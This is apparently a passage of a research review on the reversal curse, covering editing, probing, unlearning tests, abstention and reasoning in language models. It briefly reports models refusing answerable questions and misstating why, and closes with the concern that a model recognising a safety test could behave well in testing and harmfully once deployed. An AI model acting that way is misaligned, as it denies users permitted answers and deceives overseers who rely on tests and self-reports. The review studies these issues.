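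The researchers edited a model's fact about who a woman's husband was, replacing him with another man with the same family name. They trained only the output weights of one feed-forward layer and stopped once the model had learned the new fact. They made 50 such edits per model and repeated the test for each of the 12 layers. After the edits, they checked whether the model gave the woman as the new husband's wife and whether its answers about the couple's children had changed to match.

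Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly. In the models that had overcome the reversal curse, the edit usually spread to the related facts, but in the others it almost never did. Edits spread better in models where the bilinear probe worked better (R² = 0.939, where 1 would mean that a straight line predicts one exactly from the other).

This is the best evidence from editing that a transformer *can* use the same stored structure to answer forward and reverse questions. However, the correlation is less impressive than it looks. The models mostly either succeeded or failed at reversal, and two separate clusters of points can produce a high R² even if there is little relationship within each cluster. The correlation also doesn't show that the bilinear structure caused the edits to spread, since whatever lets a model generalise could have produced both the structure and the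 spread.

Shared names could also have helped. Family members have the same middle and last names, so the keys at the ends of their names may be similar, and an edit made for one person could partly activate for another. This can't be the full explanation, because the models that failed had learned the same names.

Kim and colleagues also found a mismatch like the one Hase and colleagues reported. The bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9, but edits spread best from layers 1 to 4. They suggest that an edit has to change a person's representation while the network is still building it.

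The invented families are a very favourable case. Half of them had every fact stated in both directions, and each person appeared in many facts, as both subject and object. By contrast, most of the invented celebrities in the original experiments had one fact stated in one order. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that large models trained on ordinary text form the same structure.

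### Edits to diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are trained to fill in either end of a fact. Guo and colleagues found that in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, this training does not make an edit in one direction reach the other more easily.

Guo and colleagues first traced how these models recall facts by hiding the subject, whereas the ROME paper added noise to it. In LLaDA, attention in the first layer copies the wording of the relation to the position of whichever entity is visible. The next eight feed-forward layers use the combined vector, which they call the *factual access state*, to look up the fact. This vector depends on the entity, the wording of the relation and the direction of the question, so different questions about one fact produce different keys.

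An autoregressive model can't build the same key in "Paris is the capital of" because its representation at "Paris" can't include information from later words. A diffusion model can build that key, and it can also build one at "England" when "Paris" is hidden.

The researchers therefore distinguish *availability* from *reachability*. The reverse direction is available if the model's design lets it predict the subject from the object. An edit is reachable from a reverse question only if the question produces a key that activates the edit. The reverse direction is available in diffusion models, but this does not guarantee that an edit is reachable from a reverse question.

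Tests on BAKE used three kinds of edit. The first writes a key and value for the forward direction only. The second adds a separate key and value for the reverse direction. The third, called Multi-View Edit, also writes a key and value for each direction, but derives them from many versions of the same sentence. Some versions hide 40% or 70% of the words that express the relation, and others add text around the sentence. For each direction, the method averages the keys from all versions and finds one value that works for every version.

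| Edit | LLaDA, forward | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, forward | Dream, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% | – | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 95.5% | 22.5% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 97.0% | 42.0% | 94.1% | 73.0% |
| Multi-View Edit | 98.5% | 63.2% | 97.7% | 83.6% |

The forward edit barely changed the reverse scores, but it raised scores on yes-or-no questions by 8 points for LLaDA and 14 for Dream. As with the autoregressive models, the edit helped when the question contained the subject's name.

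Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly each question activated the edit, using the same fraction as in the Paris example. In LLaDA, reverse questions activated a forward edit at an average strength of 0.08, close to the 0.1 assumed in that example. Adding a reverse key raised the average to 0.56, and the full method raised it to 0.61. The average for questions about unrelated subjects stayed at 0.03.

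Activation rose only slightly from the second kind of edit to the third, but LLaDA's reverse score rose by 21 points, so better keys probably explain only part of the gain. A value that has to work for many versions of a sentence may also be more effective once a question activates it. The results for reworded forward questions support this, because the full method more than doubled the edit's effect on the answers while activation barely changed.

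The high scores also overstate how well an edited model answers when it writes freely. On a separate set of questions that the models had answered wrongly before editing, Multi-View Edit made 32.5% of LLaDA's answers and 44.6% of Dream's at least partly correct. With reworded questions, most answers were still wrong.

Multi-View Edit writes an entry for each direction, so it can change both answers even if the model has no shared record of the fact. An activation of 0.08 explains why the forward edit did not affect the reverse answer, but it doesn't show how the model stored the original fact. When the researchers hid the subject instead of the object, tracing again pointed to the early layers. The two lookups therefore happen in the same part of the network, but they could still use separate entries because they start from different keys and produce different answers.

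## What internal measurements reveal: one shared record or two entries

Researchers can also measure a model's activations while it reads a question, without changing any of its facts. Most of these measurements follow only the path from the first entity to the second. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared both directions inside the same models and found little sign of a shared record, though their tests could have missed one.

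### What a probe can show

A linear probe takes an activation vector h and gives each possible answer a score, w · h + b, with w and b learned separately for each answer. Suppose researchers train a probe to pick a person's employer from the vector at that person's name. If it then picks the right employers for people outside its training data, the vectors must contain information about employers.

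The model may still not use that information. Suppose a vector has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers compute the score for "Meta" as 3h₁ + 0h₂. If h₂ is 1 for everyone who works at Meta and −1 for everyone else, a probe that reads h₂ will always identify who works there, but changing h₂ would never change the model's answer.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a fact could often be read from GPT-J's internal vectors even when the model wrote something else. They wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then leave a third statement for the model to finish. GPT-J's top choice was the true answer only 2% of the time. A linear readout of the vector at the last mention of the subject, here England, ranked the true answer first 54% of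 the time.

A probe can also learn to solve the task by itself, so its success may reveal little about the model. Researchers guard against this by limiting the probe's training or comparing its results with those on a control task. A stronger check is to change the vector and see whether the model's answer changes as expected. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can read.

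A probe provides evidence of a reverse link only if it finds "Cruise" in the activations at Pfeiffer's name, in a text that doesn't mention Cruise.

### Where a model attaches facts to a name

The part of *Physics of Language Models* on storage uses two probes on models trained on invented biographies. The first reads the model's last layer at six places in a biography, each just before one of the six attributes. From each place, it predicts all the attributes still to come. If it can already correctly predict "Meta Platforms" after "Anya Briar Forger was born on", the model has linked the employer to the name. The second probe is stricter because the model receives only the full name.

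A model can memorise a biography without linking every detail in it to the person. If the employer is always the fifth detail, the model can predict it from the earlier ones, for example by learning that someone born on this date who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. The model can then recite the text but can't use this link to answer a question that gives only the name.

Changing the training text changed which of the two the models learned. The probe columns below show how often the first probe identified the first token of an attribute before any attribute had appeared. Always guessing the most common token would score 2.5% for the birth city and 1.5% for the employer. The last column shows accuracy on forward questions after finetuning on questions about other people.

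| Biographies per person | Probe: birth city | Probe: employer | Forward questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in fixed order | 5.9% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in fixed order | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, shuffled five times | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised its training text almost perfectly, but the probe could not predict the employer until the last position before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to 99.5%. Finetuning didn't fix this. Accuracy on forward questions closely followed the second probe's accuracy when it was given only the name.

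The researchers also added 100,000 other people, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and left the text about the original people unchanged. Forward accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the probes found more of their attributes at their names. Training on some people's varied biographies therefore seems to affect where a model stores facts about others. Berglund and colleagues had hoped for a similar effect when they included facts about some celebrities in both orders, but this did not help their models reverse facts about the other celebrities.

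The last row of the table matters most for reversal, because the same kind of text, with five shuffled wordings per person, produced near-zero accuracy on reverse questions in the experiments described earlier. A model can thus hold all six attributes at a person's name, in a form that a linear probe reads almost without error, and still be unable to recall the name from the attributes. This favours the one-way view and rules out the simpler explanation that the models had learned the facts badly. It does not exclude a weak reverse link, because both probes only read attributes from names.

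The researchers also trained a BERT-style model, hiding 15% of the words and letting every position use the text on both sides. The second probe could read birth dates and most subjects of study from the name, but did poorly on the other attributes, probably because the model could easily restore a hidden "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it without connecting the city to the person. Masked training can fix the reversal curse, but at a low masking rate it doesn't reliably link even the forward fact to the name.

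### Running a relation backwards

If a model computed "has as mother" with a simple enough formula, one might hope to run the formula in reverse. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a single linear map can stand in for everything a model does between reading a subject and predicting an object:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the vector at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object. Each relation has its own W and b, which the researchers calculated from the model instead of training them like a probe's weights. They took eight examples of a relation, calculated how small changes in s change o in each, and averaged the results. Because this underestimated the size of the changes in o, they multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

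They tested 47 relations, using only facts the model already got right, and counted a success when the map and the full model agreed on the first token of the answer. For 48% of the relations, the map succeeded for most subjects. Results varied widely, as these examples from GPT-J show. The last column, explained below, gives the success rate of edits based on the inverse of W.

| Relation | Map agrees with model | Edit succeeds |
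|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 92% | 99% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 99% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 76% | 94% |
| Person's mother | 14% | 39% |
| Person's father | 7% | 28% |
| Company's chief executive | 6% | 31% |

The relation in the Cruise example is among those the map captures worst. GPT-J correctly named the mother of about 183 of 994 people, so it can recall some of these facts, but it must find them by a more complicated route. The lowest-scoring relations tend to have people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a model to encode them linearly in one layer.

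The inverse of W served to change a model's answer. Given "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J predicts "trumpet". For Cat Stevens, it predicts "guitar". To make the model give Davis a guitar, the researchers shifted his vector by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o is the final vector for Davis and o′ the one for Stevens. High success rates show that the model does use the information that W reads, which an ordinary probe could not have established.

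They describe the shifted vector as an approximation of Stevens's own, but they tested only whether the model now predicted "guitar". That doesn't show that the inverse recovered the person from the instrument. Suppose that the first number in a vector stands for the instrument and the second for the person, with Davis at (2, 1) and Stevens at (−2, 3). The map for "plays the instrument" uses only the first number, so inverting it gives a shift of (−4, 0), which moves Davis to (−2, 1). The model will now answer "guitar", but the number that stands for the person is still Davis's.

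Inverting the map can't recover information that the map discards. The dataset has 513 musicians and only six instruments, so no map from instrument to musician could give the right name every time. The researchers also had to use an approximate inverse that drops the weakest directions in W, because a full inverse mostly amplified noise. Those directions may include the information that distinguishes one guitarist from another. The relation between people and their mothers would be a fairer test, because nearly every person in the data has a different mother, but the linear map hardly works for that relation.

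Even if the inverse were perfect, the researchers would have calculated it outside the model, and nothing in these results suggests that GPT-J does the same calculation when it reads a reverse question. The findings fit a one-way lookup, in which the model has a forward map but does not use its inverse. But they aren't evidence against a shared record, because the researchers did not look for one.

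Later work supports the idea that a model adds information to a subject's vector before it selects an attribute. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) examined seven models and found that a measure of how much the model had added to the subject's vector predicted which relations a linear map could capture. The paper also cites evidence that how well the map fits depends on the model, the layer and the wording of the relation, so the percentages for GPT-J may not hold for other models.

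### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

Some internal measurements find facts that a model fails to recall, as expected under the second view. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge by how well a model's scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given question, K is the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model writes the answer, or internal, from a probe that reads the model's activations after it has processed the question together with a candidate answer.

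For example, Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model gave "Volvo" a higher probability than three of the wrong answers, and "Volvo Buses" a higher probability than none of them, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 3/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, for a K of 1.

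Gekhman and colleagues asked three models roughly 1,700 such questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The internal score beat every external one for all three models and all four relations, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate for 9% of the questions, although the model had never written it.

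Simpler studies train a classifier to label single statements true or false. The classifier could succeed by detecting how uncertain the model is, even if the model does not encode the right answer. Ranking all the candidate answers to the same question makes that explanation less likely.

The results support the claim that models store more than they can recall, but they don't show that the extra knowledge runs in both directions. Every question gives the subject of a Wikidata entry and asks for the object, in a single wording. Wikidata treats a book as the subject and its author as the object, but the training text may have named either one first. Some of these questions may therefore be reverse questions in the sense used here, and nobody knows which.

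Asking in both directions would not resolve this either. The probe uses a vector taken after the model has processed the candidate answer, so the model could check that name with a forward lookup, as it could in the multiple-choice tests of Calderon and colleagues. The probe shows that the model can link the two names when given both, but not whether it could recall Cruise's name when given only Pfeiffer's.

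### Comparing a fact with its reverse

Coda-Forno and colleagues measured the two directions against each other. They worked with models that had overcome the reversal curse, because only these could be expected to have a shared record. Their paper, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, uses four datasets:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. A fact is a sequence of three tokens, written here as A > B, and its reverse is B < A.
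- Nonsense Entities has 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity is the set of names and descriptions from Berglund and colleagues.
- Semantic Structure is the invented hierarchy of 110 categories that Lampinen and colleagues used.

Training included many facts in both orders so the models could learn which relations are reversible. The test facts appeared only in the forward order. For Simple Reversal, the training data contained 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sequences and left out the reverse of 200 facts.

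The researchers compared three training objectives: ordinary next-token prediction, masked training, and masked finetuning. Masked finetuning keeps the left-to-right model and puts a copy of the sentence with blanks before the full sentence, as in "___ > B, A > B". The model learns to predict only the full sentence.

Models trained on next-token prediction scored close to zero on the reverse questions. The table shows the results for the other two objectives. The last column shows the results when the researchers never hid A, so the model never had to predict it. The paper gives the scores for the fourth dataset only in a chart.

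| Dataset | Masked training | Masked finetuning | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The gap between the two middle columns may be due to differences between the models rather than the objectives. On the datasets in ordinary language, masked training used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and masked finetuning used a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The models also differ in design and pretraining.

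The zeros in the last column are the clearest result. During training, these models saw both entities, practised filling in B and the relation, and saw the reverse form of many other facts. But without practice in producing A itself, they never named it from B.

In masked finetuning, the model trains on text such as "___ > B, A > B", where the blanked copy mentions B before the model has to write A. Ordinary next-token prediction can therefore learn the step from B to A, which is the order a reverse question needs. This doesn't require the model to represent a fact and its reverse as the same fact.

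In another test, the researchers trained a masked model on forward facts, sometimes hiding A and the relation but never B. They then asked for B in the forward direction, using the same sentences the model had trained on. It scored 0%, although B had been visible at every training step. Frequent exposure to an entity is evidently not enough for a network to learn to produce it. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that many developers finetune chat models only on the answers, not the prompts, which could have the same effect on names that appear only in prompts.

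The successful models produced the first entity only where the relation called for it, so they had learned more than a loose association between two names. When the researchers gave them "glon are more dangerous than ___", which swaps the names without inverting the relation, the models never answered "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues grant that one could call this real generalisation in behaviour, however the models store the fact.

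### The distance between two activations

To look at the storage, the researchers recorded the activations inside the feed-forward layers at the point where the model fills in the answer. They did this for A > ___ and for B < ___, and measured the cosine distance between the two vectors:

distance(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The distance between two facts is 0 if their vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. For comparison, Coda-Forno and colleagues also measured how far the forward fact was from facts with the same first entity, facts with the same relation, and unrelated facts, and averaged the results over 20 facts. In both kinds of model, the reverse fact stayed far from the forward one through all the layers. They take this as a sign that the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

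The test uses only twenty facts. More fundamentally, it compares the internal state of a model about to write B with that of a model about to write A, and these states should differ even if both answers come from the same weights. In the bilinear structure that Kim and colleagues found, for example, a single matrix maps Emily to Julian's vector, (0, 1), and its transpose maps Julian to Emily's vector, (1, 0). The cosine distance between the two results is 1, as large as for two unrelated people, even though both come from one record.

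A large distance is therefore evidence against one kind of shared record, a common pattern of activations that appears whichever direction the question is asked in. It is only weak evidence about whether the two questions use shared weights.

The researchers recognised part of this problem and tried a second test. Two vectors can be far apart but still be related in a regular way. In some models of word meaning, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is nearly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If reversal worked like that, subtracting the vector for a reverse fact from the vector for its forward fact would give roughly the same result every time. The researchers trained a probe to tell whether a difference came from a fact and its reverse or from a fact and some other fact. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

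After masked finetuning, the probe could not distinguish a reversal from a jump to an unrelated fact. After masked training, it mainly confused reversals with jumps to another fact about the same first entity. Reversals had no recognisable pattern of their own in either case. The paper is inconsistent about which method produces stronger clustering by first entity. Its distance results show more clustering after masked finetuning, but its probe results and conclusion indicate more after masked training.

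Coda-Forno and colleagues caution that the probe detects only linear structure, so the models could contain a regular nonlinear mapping between a fact and its reverse. The probe could also miss some linear mappings. Suppose reversing a fact always swaps the two numbers in its vector. Then (3, 1) becomes (1, 3), and the difference is (2, −2). For another fact, (1, 3) becomes (3, 1), and the difference is (−2, 2). The differences cancel out on average, so a linear probe that reads only the differences would not find the rule.

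The experiments favour two entries, mainly because of the training results. If forward practice with A > B had built a record that also worked for B < A, hiding A should not have been necessary. The activations are consistent with two entries but could not have proved that there are two. All the models were small and had overcome the curse through masking. A model that reversed facts in another way might store them differently, as the bilinear networks seem to.

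### One entity with two representations

In Wang and Sun's account, a transformer stores the same fact twice because it doesn't connect an entity it reads with the same entity when it predicts it. They trace this to the binding problem, the question in neuroscience and psychology of how a brain combines information from many places into a single percept or concept. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics, and later about the political centre of the French Revolution, thinks of the same Paris both times.

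Their earlier result, that transformers can learn reversal when each entity is a single symbol, fits this idea. When they gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities, ordinary transformers scored 0.0% in reverse. Neither changing the depth nor using the same token vectors for input and output helped. It makes sense that sharing the vectors didn't help, because a model has to assemble an entity from its two tokens when reading but writes it one token at a time. Sharing the vectors doesn't make the assembled entity match the one the model is about to write.

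To bring an entity's two representations together, Wang and Sun changed what the model predicts. Its lower layers, which they call the recognition module, turn a name into one vector. Its upper layers take the first entity and the relation and predict a vector for the second entity. Training pushes this prediction towards the vector that the recognition module produces for the correct name, so the same module supplies an entity's vector both when it is the subject and when it is the answer. The design follows JEPA, an architecture Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, in which a network predicts abstract representations instead of raw data.

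With one layer in each part, the model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.864 out of 1 on reverse facts. It had trained on the test facts in one direction only, and its data contained no blanks or reversed copies of them. Deeper models did worse, and the score fell to 0.230 with three recognition layers and 18 upper layers. Sharing each name token among more entities also lowered the scores.

Wang and Sun explain this by a second problem, which they call entanglement. A network can't adjust the vector for one entity directly. It has to change weights that other entities use as well. Let a and b be the vectors for two entities, and α and β the neuron activations that produce them. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss with respect to a and b, and η is the learning rate, then one training step changes a by

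Δa = −η ‖α‖² g_a − η (α · β) g_b

The first term is the intended update to a. The second comes from b's update and disappears only if the two entities activate no neurons in common. For example, if α = (1, 1, 0), β = (0, 1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, then Δa = −0.2 g_a − 0.1 g_b, so b's update affects a at half the strength of a's own. Updates for people with similar names would tend to interfere in this way even if the people had nothing else in common.

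Making the layers wider helped a little. Replacing the last part of the recognition module with a memory layer, which activates only a few of a very large number of units, helped much more. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the two versions had almost the same number of effective parameters (61.1 million with wider layers and 61.4 million with the memory layer). An ordinary transformer with a memory layer still failed, which suggests that entanglement matters only once the model represents an entity consistently.

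The same design could use reversal as a step in a calculation. After training on the separate facts that X equals 5, Y equals 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it often ranked 8 first as the value of Z, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718. Ordinary transformers failed at this task too. To succeed, a model has to turn "the result 8 is Z" into "Z is 8" and store it for use with later facts.

These experiments favour the third view, that the limit comes from how a network learns, not from an inherent inability. They also offer a reason for the one-way storage described by the first view. Wang and Sun regard masking and reversed text as workarounds, because the two directions still don't form one piece of knowledge. Coda-Forno and colleagues' later measurements agree with this. The evidence for the cause is indirect, however. Wang and Sun built a model in which an entity's vectors as subject and as object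 had to match, and found that it could reverse facts, but they did not compare the two vectors inside an ordinary transformer.

They acknowledge that they also gave the model a lot of help. The design specifies in advance where in the network an entity's vector is, and the training data included every fact about 50,000 other entities in both directions. The memory layer in effect gives each name its own vector, which works because every name in the data belongs to exactly one entity. In ordinary text, a woman may appear under her maiden name in one document and her married name in another, and the memory layer would make it harder for the model to learn that both names refer to the same person.

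## How far a model's recall can be trusted

A model can recall a fact when a question starts from one name and fail when it starts from the other, so one failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. This matters most when someone wants to prove that a model no longer has a fact.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it stops giving out chosen information, such as a person's private details or instructions for making a weapon, while keeping the rest of its knowledge. Researchers usually test this by asking the model about the information. If they ask only in the forward direction, they can miss information the model still gives in reverse. For example, a model might fail to say what illness a named patient has, yet name the patient when given the illness, the town and the year. The editing experiments make this plausible,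 because changing a forward answer almost never changed the reverse one.

*RWKU* (2024) is a benchmark for removing what models know about 200 famous people. Its 13,131 tests include nine types of adversarial question, one of which is the reverse question. After unlearning, models revealed more on the adversarial and fill-in-the-blank questions than on plain ones. But this doesn't show how much of the leak came from reverse questions, because the benchmark's adversarial score takes the worst response across all the reformulations, including role-playing and translation (*Learning What to Forget*, 2026).

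*GONE* (2026) uses a language model to write inverse questions from Wikidata facts. Each question must have the fact's first entity as its answer and must not contain that entity. But the question may draw on a description as well as the second entity. If the description alone is enough to identify the answer, a correct reply doesn't show that the link between the two entities survived.

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, separately scores how often a model identifies a person from an attribute, a record or something visible in an image. This score is closer to what a privacy test needs. A reply counts if the expected answer appears anywhere in it, so a list of five people that includes the right one would count as a success. Counting such a list is reasonable for privacy, since even a short list narrows the search.

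A reverse score also has to be compared with the model's reverse score before unlearning. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 forward questions and 10 of 100 reverse questions before unlearning, then 5 forward and 8 reverse questions afterwards. It may still have 8 of its original 10 reverse answers, so the low reverse score of 8% is weak evidence that the unlearning worked in that direction. *RWKU* reduces this problem by using widely available models to select questions about facts those models already know.

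A fact that the model can't recall in either direction may still follow from other facts that it can recall. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests this with invented families. If unlearning removes "Emily's child is Mark" but leaves "Mark's mother is Emily", anyone can work out the missing fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises two common benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, for overlooking such reconstruction. Its own task, which it calls a "reverse" challenge, is to find the premises that imply a removed fact so that unlearning can remove them too. This is a different sense of "reverse" from the one in "reversal curse".

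Measurements of unlearned models give a further reason for caution. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moves step by step from a model's original weights θ₀ to its unlearned weights θᵤ:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

As t rises from 0 to 1, the model first stops reproducing the wording of the target text, and later loses more of the knowledge behind it. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found that the correct answer still ranked high in the last layers of an unlearned Llama 2 model. In some runs in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), accuracy fell sharply and then recovered completely after further training. The weights may therefore still contain a fact even when a developer finds no leak in either direction.

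### Wrong names and refusals

Kitouni and colleagues treat the reversal curse as a case of hallucination, in which a model writes something false even though the right information was in its training data. A model that admitted it couldn't answer the reverse question would do little harm.

The WikiProfile results suggest that wrong answers are much more common than refusals. Calderon and colleagues graded more than 95% of responses as simply right or wrong. The rest included refusals, partly correct answers and unverifiable answers. They tested each fact with a pair of forward questions, a pair of reverse questions and a pair of encoding tasks, and dropped the fact if they could grade neither answer in at least one pair. This removed only 1.3% of facts for GPT-5, but the model failed reverse questions on 26% of the facts it encoded. Most of those failures must therefore have included definite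 wrong answers.

The instructions are part of the reason, since Calderon and colleagues told the models to reply with only a short answer, which does little to encourage "I don't know". The researchers also did not report refusals by direction, so GPT-5 may have declined reverse questions somewhat more often than forward ones.

A breakdown of errors by direction shows that the strongest models failed only the reverse questions for 40–50% of the facts they did not know, and failed in both directions for another 15–30%. A developer who asked only forward questions would wrongly count the first group as known.

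Allowing a model to decline creates the opposite problem. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose "Unknown", then asked them again without that option. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, but the models averaged about 66%. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they must have known about 32% of the answers:

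0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66

When asked why they had declined to answer, the models described the question as unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time. These were not reverse questions, and picking from options is easier than recall. But the result shows that a model can refuse to answer, just as it can give a wrong name, even when it is able to use the relevant fact, and that its own explanation for refusing is unreliable.

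### Thinking before answering

Thinking narrows the gap between forward and reverse recall in most of the stronger models that Calderon and colleagues tested. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking would help even with simple facts, where there is nothing to work out. They used three models that can answer with thinking on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B), so the weights were the same in both conditions. The 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions.

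Their main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model is right with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Pass@k measures what a model can recall within k attempts, which may be far more than someone who asks once will see. Thinking raised pass@k for every model and both collections, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

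One possible reason is that each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it has to answer. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows how often a single answer was correct. The last two rows come from a simulation in which the researchers kept only some of the model's reasoning texts.

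| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only thinking that states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only thinking whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Repeating the filler sentence to full length worked better than including it only once, so switching to thinking mode can't explain the whole gain. But on SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose only until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

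The other explanation is *factual priming*, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that answered the question, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did much better with these facts than with filler of the same length. For instance, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man. It answered correctly when given the facts about earlier kings from its own thinking, but named the seventh king when given filler.

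Gekhman and colleagues conclude that such facts account for most of the benefit of thinking. In the table, however, meaningless filler provides most of the improvement in single answers (5.6 of 7.3 points on one collection and 9.7 of 11.2 on the other). They base their conclusion on repeated sampling, where filler fell further short. The lists could still contain the answer's name, as long as no statement linked it to the question, so some of the benefit may come from recognising a candidate answer, which is easier than recalling one.

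*Thinking to Recall* reports that the models' thinking tends to list candidate answers, related facts and plans for a search. This fits the idea that thinking helps with reverse questions by producing names that the model can then check in the forward direction. The paper can't confirm this, because it doesn't sort its questions by direction.

Relying on the claims a model writes while reasoning is risky, because some of them are false. In one study, a model with web search checked every factual claim in up to 100 reasoning texts per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the texts without errors led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false claim. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

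A hard question could lead a model both to state false facts and to answer wrongly, so the researchers also compared texts about the same question. For each question, they plotted the success rate of texts with false facts against the rate of texts without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers take a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts do harm. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because a question needed only ten texts of each kind to be included. Random error in rates based on so few texts flattens a fitted line even if false facts have no effect.

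Selecting texts whose facts are all correct raised accuracy by about three points. That is useful for training, but a user who can look up every intermediate fact could look up the answer directly.

Asking a model to think does not always make its recall more reliable. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models trained to do it give correct answers more consistently. By contrast, merely prompting the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to be right nearly every time. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to think do not produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can improve it.

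### Putting the source text back

A model that thinks before answering still depends on what it can recall from its weights. Supplying the source text avoids this problem, since models easily reverse facts that are in the prompt. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connect this contrast to experiments with rats. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will pass food in a maze without stopping. If it is hungry later, it runs straight to where the food was, so it must have learned the location before it had a use for it.

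Some researchers argue that training a model to answer one question about a text mostly fails to teach it to answer other questions about that text from memory. Training on the text with a question and its right answer teaches the model to answer that question later without the text. But it generally doesn't teach the model to answer a different question without the text, even if the model could answer it when given the text. For example, training on "Plato taught Aristotle" with the question "Whom did Plato teach?" generally doesn't teach the model to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" from memory.

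To test the remedy, they trained small transformers on a dataset designed like the Simple Reversal set that Coda-Forno and colleagues used, and held back 200 reversed facts for testing. An ordinary model scored close to zero on those facts. A second model was also given a training document containing the relevant fact, along with irrelevant documents, during both training and testing. It answered most of the held-back questions correctly. Irrelevant documents alone brought no substantial improvement, so the benefit did not come simply from having more text.

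The model also had to learn how to use a document. In the successful version, 12.5% of the training sequences included a fact and its reverse together. Without these sequences, the model with retrieval scored only about 12%, even though it still received the right document. Large language models probably don't need special training for this, because they have been trained on much text that states a fact and then uses it in another form.

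Another benchmark in *Latent learning* shows the same weakness beyond pairs of names. The models learned 4,096 codebooks, each listing which symbol replaces which, and practised encoding messages. For some codebooks, the practice messages left out certain symbols on the list. The models could recite the list and could encode those symbols when the list was in the prompt, but they scored near zero on encoding them without it, a failure that retrieval also solved.

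The main limitation is that the experimenters chose the relevant document themselves. A real system has to find it, which Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. For reverse questions, a text search has an advantage over a model's weights because it can find a sentence containing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" wherever the name appears in it. Search is harder when a description shares no words with the source or when several people have the same name.

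### What a model can work out about its own situation

The order of the training text may also affect what a model can infer about itself. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model uses information from its training documents that its prompt doesn't mention. They were concerned that a model that had read about a safety test during training might recognise the test, behave well in it and act harmfully once in use. Berglund and colleagues came across the reversal curse during this project.

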